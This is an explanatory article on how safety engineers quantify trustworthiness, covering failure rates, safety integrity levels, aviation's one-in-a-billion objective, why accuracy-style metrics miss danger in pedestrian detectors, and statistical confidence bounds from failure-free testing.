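# Measuring the Trustworthiness of Systems That Rely on Machine Learning

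## How safety was measured before machine learning

Safety engineering aims to keep machines such as aircraft, reactors, trains and cars from injuring people. Since at least the 1960s, safety engineers have based much of their case that a machine is safe on numbers, such as how many times a part fails per hour, how likely an emergency shutdown is to fail when a reactor needs it, and how rare a fatal malfunction must be before a regulator will accept an aircraft design. Some of these machines now depend on functions that a learning algorithm fitted to examples, rather than functions that a programmer wrote. An American committee studied the consequences in the National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The committee was asked which metrics of trustworthiness engineers already use for safety-critical systems, which of them apply to systems that rely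 on machine learning, and what new ones such systems need. Its brief also gave, as an example, the harder question of what it means for a system that relies on machine learning to be correct.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers distinguish between faults and failures. A fault is a defect in a part or a design, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong constant in a program, and it can have no effect for years. A failure is the event in which something stops working as intended. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that airliner systems are safe enough, counts both malfunction and loss of function as failures. John Rushby writes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. For example, a pilot will turn to the backup instrument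 if the altimeter goes dead, but may not if it reads 500 feet too high.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian without braking. Harm means injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Under the definitions that the National Academies committee adapted from an international guide for standards writers, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, which depends on the setting. For example, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between airline and military service.

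Reliability, unlike safety, is how dependably a system performs its function under the conditions its designers expected. A lift that stops between floors at the slightest sign of a fault is unreliable but quite safe. A plant controller may kill someone by reliably carrying out a badly conceived instruction. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the risk that remains when every part works as intended but the situation is beyond what the system can handle. This risk matters a great deal for trained models, since a camera system can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it is broken.

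### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

Classical reliability calculations deal with random hardware failures, in which individual parts fail at unpredictable times. The basic quantity is the failure rate, λ, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour or a mile. If λ is constant, a part that has run for a thousand hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If a period t is divided into n short slices, the part survives each slice with a probability of about 1 − λt/n and all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows. A part with λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore has a probability of about 0.9999 of surviving a ten-hour flight, which means about one failure in 10,000 flights.

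The assumption of a constant failure rate holds only for the middle of a part's life. The FAA therefore wants rates for mature components, which are past the early failures of new parts but have not begun to wear out.

Engineers can derive very small failure rates from such modest ones. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which can fly it, each with λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and both working at take-off. On a ten-hour flight, each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and both fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a figure engineers can reach without flying a billion hours. If a channel can fail unnoticed, they count the time from its last check instead of from take-off. One limit the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1000, which for this channel means a check at least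 every 100 hours.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is valid only if the channels fail independently. If an applicant cannot show independence, the FAA treats the whole set of failures as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

Systematic failures are where independence goes wrong. A systematic failure comes from a design or specification error and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If both channels run the same program with the same mistake in it, the input that defeats one defeats the other in the same instant, and the second channel adds nothing. Nor can an engineer look up a λ for the mistake, because programs do not wear out. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, from a company that sells software-testing tools, states the position bluntly: for component failures engineers can calculate a system's probability of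 failure, and for design errors there is no agreed way of doing so. (Whether a program that always gives the same output for the same input can have a failure probability at all is a fair question, and trained models inherit it.)

### Per hour or per demand

Some safety functions, such as steering and flight control, operate continuously, and engineers set a limit on their dangerous failures per hour. Others operate only when needed. A shutdown valve, for example, may stand idle for years before it has to close. Engineers measure these functions by their probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the function fails when it is needed.

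IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems across industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one band on the scale for low demand and another on the scale for high demand. Tables 2 and 3 of the standard's first part list the bands. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the line between low and high demand at one demand a year.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
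|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The columns are four powers of ten apart because a year has 8,760 hours, or nearly 10,000. A function that is called on once a year and fails once in 10,000 calls lets a dangerous event through about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is close to the upper limit of SIL 4 in the per-hour column.

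To choose a safety integrity level (SIL) for a safety function that acts only on demand, an engineer needs to know how often demands will occur and what rate of accidents society will tolerate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. If pressure in a vessel runs too high once in ten years, and the tolerable rate of explosions is one in 20,000 years, the relief system may fail on at most 0.00005/0.1 = 0.0005 of its demands, which corresponds to SIL 3.

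Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* has its users add the hourly rates of dangerous failure for each part in a chain to get the rate for the whole function. A sensor at 2 × 10⁻⁸, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁸ and a valve at 5 × 10⁻⁸ give a total of 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is within SIL 3 but close to its limit. The target applies to the whole function, so each part is allowed only a share of it.

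### Aviation's one in a billion

Civil aviation has its own scale, which grades failure conditions by the severity of their effects. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that failures or errors cause or contribute to. Each grade has a safety objective, which is the highest probability or rate allowed in the safety assessment. The values below are the FAA's for transport aircraft.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Term | Average probability per flight hour |
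|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress and possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
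| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA does not require a calculation for minor conditions, so the 10⁻³ is for reference. For the two rarest grades, "on the order of" means that a factor of three is acceptable, so a catastrophic condition at 3 × 10⁻⁹ could still pass.

The FAA traces the 10⁻⁹ figure to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The authorities took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours, and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour in total. Checking every cause against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

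The 10⁻⁹ figure is one failure condition's share of the risk allowed for one type of aircraft, and two of the three figures used to derive it are round guesses. The FAA does not regard such values as accident-rate goals, and it will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the condition can occur. It also limits averaging. The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's total flight hours. If a danger exists only during landing, the applicant may not average it over hours of cruise and must meet the requirement per flight. Test scores for trained models seldom come with any such limit on averaging.

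### Software without a failure rate

None of this arithmetic covers the software in the flight computer. Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, which the FAA still considers workable for simple systems. Complex systems have too many states to test, or nobody can list them all. Aviation therefore uses development assurance, which is planned, systematic work meant to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

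For software, the accepted guidelines are DO-178C, issued in December 2011. According to Rapita Systems, its five levels are based on how a software failure would affect the system, and they determine how rigorously the software must be developed and tested. They range from Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to Level E, for software with no effect on safety. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) reproduces an outline of the standard, which includes tests that developers derive from written requirements, measurements of how much of the program's structure those tests exercise, and a record tracing requirements through to code and tests.

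Summary tables such as Rapita's print a failure rate beside each software level. Those rates are objectives for the aircraft's failure conditions, but readers can mistake them for failure rates of the software. Nobody can show by measurement that a Level A program fails once in a billion hours, or derive such a figure from the level. The level is evidence of how hard people looked for mistakes. Many standards outside aviation rely on the same kind of evidence, for the same reason.

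### When the function is learned

DO-178C's checks start from written requirements, but most of what a trained model does has no written requirement. A trained model is a function fitted to example data rather than written by hand. Most commonly, developers collect many photographs, each with a label such as "pedestrian", and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the function's answers mostly agree with the labels. The National Academies committee observes that the examples are in effect the specification. The agreement is rarely complete, and even complete agreement would not guarantee a correct answer on a new photograph.

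To find out how well the model does on photographs it wasn't trained on, developers hold back some labelled examples, called the test set, and measure the model's accuracy, which is the share of them it gets right.

Accuracy depends on which examples are in the test set, and three terms help describe that dependence. The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways by day or night. The operational profile is the probability of each kind of input in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs the system receives in use and those in the training or test data.

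Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images. On a test set with nine daytime images for every night image, its error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In a taxi that drives half its hours after dark, the rate becomes 5.5%. The increase comes entirely from the change in profile, meaning the mix of day and night images. The model is the same, no part has failed, and the taxi has stayed inside its operational design domain. If it then snows, and the data contained no snow, even the separate day and night error rates no longer reliably indicate how often the detector will err.

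The FAA lets applicants support an assumption with experience from similar equipment, but only if they allow for differences in design, duty cycle and environment. Engineers usually know which differences to allow for in a pump or a relay, such as temperature and vibration, but often do not know which to allow for in a model that takes in whole images.

### 97% against one in a billion

The National Academies committee lists inherent failure rates, availability, test coverage and the traceability of requirements as the conventional metrics for software. It says that the general performance metrics machine-learning researchers use do not generally suffice for evaluating safety, and it includes this among the gaps for future research. A benchmark is a set of data points for comparing models, whereas a safety metric has to track one operational variable that matters and control for as much else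 as possible. Engineers also struggle to trace a model's good or bad score to a cause, so they cannot easily relate the score to the behaviour of the surrounding system.

The committee goes further and argues that meaningful safety metrics for the model itself are nearly impossible to develop, because a system may not recognise that it has left its operational design domain. That seems too strong. If a car fails to notice snow, an error rate measured on dry roads is useless in the snow, but it is still informative about dry roads, provided that somebody has recorded that it describes dry roads.

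To show the size of the problem, the committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of what it calls today's best computer-vision algorithm on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs labeled by object, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is a poor argument for it.

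The committee's footnote for the 97.0% figure leads to Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le's 2019 EfficientNet paper, and the figure matches the top-5 accuracy of the largest network there. Top-5 scoring counts a success if the right label is among the network's five guesses for a photograph. With a single guess, the same network was right about 84% of the time. A braking system gets only one guess, so on the committee's own terms, it should have quoted an error rate nearer 16% than 3%.

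The two figures also have different units. The 3% is an error rate per image for one component, whereas aviation's 10⁻⁹ is the probability per flight hour of a failure condition of the whole aircraft. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3% would mean about 1,080 misclassified images every hour. If each of those errors were fatal and the errors were independent, 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, and the committee would have understated the gap by more than four powers of ten. But most errors are far from fatal. ImageNet's thousand categories include over a hundred breeds of dog, and a car that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel can still brake for it. A pedestrian whom the model misses in one image may well be detected in the next, a tenth of a second later, or by radar. If errors like these are discounted, the gap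 is much smaller than the two figures suggest. The committee describes the remedy, which is to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components cannot, as the two control channels did with parts that each failed once in 100,000 hours.

The report's first chapter makes the same comparison with different numbers, a 5% error rate and a required failure rate below 10⁻⁹. It attributes this requirement to the software part of IEC 61508, but the standard's numerical bands are in its first part, and the most demanding band goes no lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The chapter also writes the target as 99.99999999%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

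Holding a trained model to 10⁻⁹ is also odd, because aviation has never required ordinary software to demonstrate such a rate. Instead, it accepts a development process built on written requirements. Trained models lack such a process, and standards bodies have only begun to work out an alternative. Nobody can convert the 3% error rate per image into a failure rate per hour until someone decides which wrong answers count as failures.

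## What counts as a failure of a trained model

If no written requirement defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, an engineer cannot look up whether a pedestrian detector's output was wrong. People still call the detector right or wrong, but they can mean three different things.

### Truth, labels and safety requirements

The most natural meaning of "correct" for a trained model is that its outputs match the truth. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, formalizes this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). He calls the trained model f and uses g for the true function, which gives the right output for every input. The model is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. But g is usually unknown, which is why developers train a model.

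In practice, developers measure how well a model's outputs agree with the labels that people gave to a test set. A safety engineer instead cares whether the whole system meets a safety requirement, such as braking in time for any person in the car's path. By that standard, a wrong output is a failure only if it causes or contributes to a hazard.

These standards can give different results for an ambiguous image. Suppose a camera at dusk shows a dark shape on the road 40 metres ahead that could be a crouching person or a bin bag. If a person and a bag can produce exactly the same pixels, there is no true function g of the image, because a function gives only one output for each input. If 30% of such images show people, a detector that always outputs "bag" for them is wrong 30% of the time, and no amount of training will improve on that. Judged by the labels, the right answer is whatever the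 annotator guessed. The safety requirement is the most useful standard here, because the car should slow down for the shape whatever it is. By that standard, a detector that always outputs "person" is better, even though it is wrong 70% of the time.

If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van and labels the image "no pedestrian", the test will record an error when a detector finds the pedestrian and a success when it misses them. Wrong labels also make it harder to tell good models apart. If 1% of the labels in a yes/no test are wrong, and the models' errors are independent of the annotators', a model that errs on 0.1% of images will disagree with about 1.10% of the labels, and a model that errs on 0.01% will disagree with about 1.01%. The scores barely differ, even though the second model makes a tenth as many errors. If a model has learned to repeat the annotators'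 mistakes, its score will overstate its accuracy.

The safety requirement is the best of these standards for defining failure, but requirements can be wrong too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) lists accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements stated. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because a requirement held back the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. Engineers also can't apply a safety requirement to a detector without knowing the car's speed, brakes and other sensors. So they need the requirement to define failure and the labels to count failures, and they need to check the labels against the truth wherever they can.

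### How a deterministic model can have a failure probability

Once trained, an image model of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. (Some other models, such as chatbots, can answer differently on each run.) The image model either always errs on a given image or never does, so it is not obvious what a 2% probability of error could refer to. The argument that it does refer to something is as follows.

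1. The model is fixed, so f(x) never changes for a given input x.
2. Each output is either correct or incorrect. Write 1_f(x) = 1 if the model errs on x, and 0 if it does not.
3. Nobody knows which input will come next. Inputs arrive at random, each with a probability Pr(x), and these probabilities make up the operational profile.
4. Errors therefore have a long-run frequency, which is the total probability of the inputs on which the model errs:

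Probability of failure = Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x), summed over all inputs x.

Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering who has worked on reliability since the 1970s, restated the reasoning in a 2015 mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, using a passage he had written thirty years earlier. He accepts that software failures are systematic, but says nobody knows when the conditions that cause one will next occur.

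A model's failure rate depends much more on how often the inputs it gets wrong occur than on how many such inputs there are. A model that gets one image wrong, where that image makes up 2% of its use, fails four times as often as a model that gets fifty images wrong that each make up 0.01%.

Pai shows that machine-learning researchers already call this sum the generalization error. They define it as the model's average loss on inputs drawn from the operational profile, where the loss is a penalty for each output. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, so its average is the probability of a wrong output. Under this loss, the generalization error therefore equals the probability of failure. Pai proves this for models that choose between two outputs.

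This is close to being true by definition, and Pai points to similar formulas in earlier work, but it has a practical use. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to calculate how component failures combine, and they conventionally leave software errors out of it. Pai includes the model's error probability in the tree alongside the hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

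The equality holds only if every wrong output counts as a failure, which the bin bag example suggests is a poor rule. Pai's proof also requires every input to have a single right answer, since 1_f(x) depends on x alone. The dusk image doesn't meet that condition, but the effect is limited. If a detector outputs "bag", the image contributes 0.3 × Pr(x) to the sum, instead of 0 or Pr(x).

### The dispute over software statistics

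Many practising engineers distrust this way of thinking, and the standards disagree about it. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, but DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software failure rates because its committee had no confidence in the available methods.

Daniels and Tudor argue against treating software failures as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each end in success or failure, with the same probability of failure every time and no influence of one trial on the next. They accept that software either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability stays the same. For example, a program whose output is wrong when a counter passes 65,535 and wraps round to zero will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. A program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then crash on 29 February 2020.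 They would rather rely on disciplined development and on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets its requirements. Tudor (2015), answering Littlewood on the same mailing list, had objected more bluntly that software either works in its context of use or does not.

In *Letter to the Editor* (2022), Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reply that the leap-year tester made a textbook mistake by not sampling the dates on which the program would run. Peter Ladkin deals with the counter in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022). A trial has to begin from a defined state, so engineers reset the memory before each run, and if they cannot, they should not use a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini also report that statistical testing worked for the main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England. The system had to fail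 on no more than one demand in a thousand, and testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. They add that their opponents' best evidence, nearly thirty years of safe airline service under DO-178B and its successor, is itself a statistical argument.

Littlewood and his allies are right that software can have a failure probability. Tudor's either-or view considers only whether a program contains a mistake, but a regulator also has to know how often the mistake will matter. The objection to failure probabilities is also weaker for many trained models than for ordinary software. The counter example relies on the program's memory of earlier runs, and Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant probability may be reasonable for simple software with no such memory. The network in Pai's paper has none, because its output depends only on the current image. The alternative Daniels and Tudor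 prefer, proving that software meets its requirements, is also harder to apply to a trained model because nobody has written down the requirement it would have to meet.

The reply does not establish that anyone knows the operational profile, or that it will stay the same. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Littlewood and Ladkin had themselves required the distribution of future inputs to be identical to the recorded one, not just similar. In their example, a customer uses software with a hidden maintenance mode and reproduces the recorded inputs exactly, except for one occasional combination that happens to switch the mode on. The software fails each time that combination occurs.

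Even a small mismatch between tested and future inputs can make a model much more likely to fail than its test results suggest. Suppose a model failed on 0.1% of inputs in testing, and that 99% of its future inputs will follow the tested profile while the other 1% could be anything. The test can't be used to estimate the failure rate on that 1%. If the model fails on all of it, its overall failure probability will be 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the tested figure.

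Ladkin and Littlewood also require testers to detect every failure and raise no false alarms, which they cannot do if labels are wrong. And engineers have to know what the inputs are. Ladkin retells the story of a ship whose radar stopped working when experimenters jammed the satellite-navigation signal. The manufacturer said the radar did not use that signal, but one small component did. For a model that takes in whole images, anything the camera can see is an input, including a smear on the lens. Pai accepts that the probability of a miss can change as the inputs drift, and ties his figure to a period over which engineers expect the profile to be stable. He does not show how to determine the length of that period.

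### Why accuracy, precision, recall and F1 do not measure danger

Even with a perfectly known profile, the sum would count a missed pedestrian and a mistaken dog breed as one failure each. The standard metrics have the same weakness. A tester compares the detector's outputs with the labels and counts true positives (TP, pedestrians it found), false negatives (FN, pedestrians it missed), false positives (FP, pedestrians it reported where there were none) and true negatives (TN, correct reports of no pedestrian). Then:

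- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported pedestrians who exist
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of existing pedestrians whom the detector found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy is the performance metric whose flaws are easiest to show. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate but misses all 10, so its recall is zero.

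Recall is one minus the share of pedestrians missed, so Mohamad Gharib and Andrea Bondavalli are not quite right to object, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, that such metrics concentrate on correct predictions and neglect the incorrect ones. The problem is that every miss counts the same. Suppose two detectors are tested on 1,000 pedestrians, 200 of them within 25 metres of the car and 800 more than 50 metres away.

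| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians found, of 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Distant pedestrians found, of 800 | 750 | 800 |
| False positives | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 95% | 95% |

A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. When detector A misses someone more than 50 metres away, the car will usually get another chance to detect them. Detector B misses a quarter of the people within 25 metres, and some of them will have just stepped out from behind a van, so the car may not detect them in time to stop. A buyer can't tell from the last three rows which detector to avoid.

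More test data would not help here. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, discusses a sign-recognition model that found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The institute lowers this to 96% to allow for the small sample, and then to about 95% to allow for doubts about the model's stated probabilities. These corrections are sensible, but they concern uncertainty about the average and don't show whether the ten missed signs were far away or right in front of the car.

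Gharib and Bondavalli propose letting the model abstain. They set two thresholds on its confidence score, accept "yes" above the upper one and "no" below the lower one, and treat everything in between as "I do not know". The thresholds must be far enough apart to keep the remaining wrong answers within a tolerable hazard rate. The new metrics report how often the model gives a usable answer. They had not yet tested the approach on data. It still counts near and distant pedestrians alike, and a car must still act if the model returns "I do not know" 15 metres from a person.

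### Errors per frame and errors per encounter

A car's camera records a pedestrian over a sequence of video frames, and a metric computed per frame can hide how the errors are distributed across that sequence.

Suppose a car encounters 100 pedestrians one at a time, each for three seconds, and its camera takes ten frames a second, for a total of 3,000 frames. One detector misses three scattered frames in every encounter. Another misses all 30 frames in ten encounters and none in the rest. Both miss 300 frames and have a recall of 90%, but the first detects every pedestrian within a fraction of a second, while the second never detects ten of them.

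The second pattern is a real risk with trained models because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a deterministic model tends to treat nearly identical frames alike. A detector that misses in one frame will therefore often miss in the next. If the misses were independent, a detector with a 10% miss rate would miss 30 frames in a row with a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. Pai accepts that outputs from successive images are not independent, and his runway-sign example separates the probability of a miss per image from the probability of a miss per taxi operation.

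False positives can also persist across frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracking system that reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. A per-frame metric counts this as 39 errors, although the car would have had to respond to only one nonexistent object.

For a function like emergency braking, the encounter is the better unit, because each encounter in which the car has to brake is a demand. The share of those encounters in which the detector fails to find the person in time is the probability of failure on demand, which safety engineers already use.

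### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Several research groups have tried to improve the standard metrics by giving dangerous objects more weight. Andrea Ceccarelli and Leonardo Montecchi, in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), score each object on how near it is, how near it will come if it and the car both keep their present velocity, and how soon that will be. A cyclist 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to one side, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, will pass within 2 metres of the car in three seconds. The standard metrics give this cyclist the same weight as a van in the same place that is pulling away, even though the van will never be closer than it is now.

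They use these scores to compute a safety-weighted recall, which falls most when the detector misses a dangerous object, and a reliability-weighted precision, which falls when false positives would disrupt the drive. They need both because a detector could achieve high recall by reporting objects everywhere. They then combine the two into a weighted version of average precision, the figure researchers most often use to rank detectors. Average precision averages a detector's precision over the range of recall it reaches as its confidence threshold changes.

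Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. In several settings, the detectors ranked best officially were not the best under the weighted metrics. The choice of metric can therefore change which detector an engineer picks, though a changed ranking does not by itself prove that the newly chosen detector is safer.

The weights are a matter of judgement and strongly affect the score. In the simplest kind of weighted recall, the tester divides the total weight of the objects found by the total weight of all objects. If a near pedestrian has a weight of 1 and a distant one 0.1, detector A scores 275/280, or 98%, and detector B scores 230/280, or 82%. If the distant weight is 0.5 instead, the scores become 96% and 92%. These percentages are not probabilities, so an engineer cannot use them in a fault tree. The assumption of constant velocity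 is also weakest for pedestrians, who can turn and step into the road.

Other groups define danger differently. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical when it is closer than a calculated safe distance. *EPSM* (2025) adds the severity of the collision that a missed object could cause. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) supplies a dataset that labels how critical it is to perceive each object, given the object's motion. A more radical approach, which *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* credits to Philion and colleagues, drops detection metrics and measures how far the detector's errors change the path that the car's planning software chooses. This comes close to judging the detector by the system's safety requirement, but faults in the planner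 can distort the result. If the planner gives too little weight to pedestrians, missing one will barely change the path, so the error will look harmless.

The best test of any such metric is whether it predicts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its own metric, USC, with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where a simulated car acts on what the detector reports and its actions affect what happens next. USC sets simple conditions on the boxes that a detector draws around objects. A box that stops short of the near side of an obstacle is more dangerous than one that stops short of the far side, yet a standard overlap score can be the same for both. Comparing a metric with the collision rate gives much stronger evidence than showing that it changes the ranking of detectors, although the collision rate still depends on which traffic situations the simulation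 contains and how often each occurs.

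## Failure rates and confidence bounds from testing

Once engineers have defined a demand and a failure, they can test the system on a sample of demands and count the failures, but the count does not directly give them the failure probability. A braking system that handles 1,000 encounters with pedestrians without a failure could have a failure probability of one in a million. It could also have one of one in 1,000, because a system that bad still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a failure. A confidence bound limits how much luck testers have to allow for by excluding failure probabilities high enough to make such a good result unlikely.

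### Tests without a failure

Let p be the system's probability of failure on demand, and assume that every test fails with probability p, whatever happened in the other tests. The system then passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a small probability α, usually 5%, and rejects every value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

A system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The smallest rejected value is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. At that value n ln(1 − p) = ln α, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

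p ≈ −ln α / n.

With α = 0.05, −ln α is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 1,000 failure-free encounters therefore support only the claim that the system fails on at most 0.3% of demands.

To claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the number rises to about 46,000. Littlewood (2000) gives this requirement in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* and reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell B protection system.

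For a function that operates continuously, the chance of running T hours without failure at a failure rate λ is e^(−λT), and the same steps give T ≈ 3/λ. Demonstrating aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

A 95% confidence level means that testers who always use this rule will state a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of their tests. They cannot conclude that this particular system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

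The test is also hard to pass. A system with a true failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the claimed 10⁻⁴, completes 30,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ does so 74% of the time. A developer who wants a good chance of demonstrating 10⁻⁴ therefore needs a system with a failure probability well below 10⁻⁵.

### Tests with failures

If the system fails k times in n tests, the tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of only 5%:

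Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing which i of the n tests fail. For small p, the answer is a constant divided by n.

| Failures seen | 95% bound after n tests | Tests needed to claim 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 105,100 |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 169,600 |

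The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 30,000 tests, sees one failure, continues to 47,400 and still claims 95% confidence is overstating it. A system with p = 10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of passing the original test and another 2.6% chance of failing once and then passing the extension, so the true confidence is about 92%, and further extensions lower it more.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

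Two papers from 1993 argue that no feasible test can demonstrate the reliability required in aviation. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

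Programmers normally fix a program each time it fails, and one can extrapolate from the improvement to estimate how much more testing it needs. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. At ten inputs a second, their target allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted trend reaches that level after 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take so long to find because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first.

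In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examine what failure-free operation shows about a program's future reliability. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no prior opinion of its reliability, its chance of running another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The assessor would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting another billion.

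A good development process does not provide the missing evidence either. On similar assumptions, if a method has produced an adequate system in all ten of its previous uses, the chance that it does so again is 11/12. The remaining 1/12 chance of an inadequate system is large when the target failure rate is one in a billion.

The target is still meaningful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, which seems a reasonable requirement for one system among many. A system might well meet it, but nobody would know until long after it entered service.

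In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that greater computing power allows much longer tests in simulation. But other doubts then dominate, such as whether the simulated environment is right and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if an output was correct, can be trusted. People often cited them as having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, but they denied this. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

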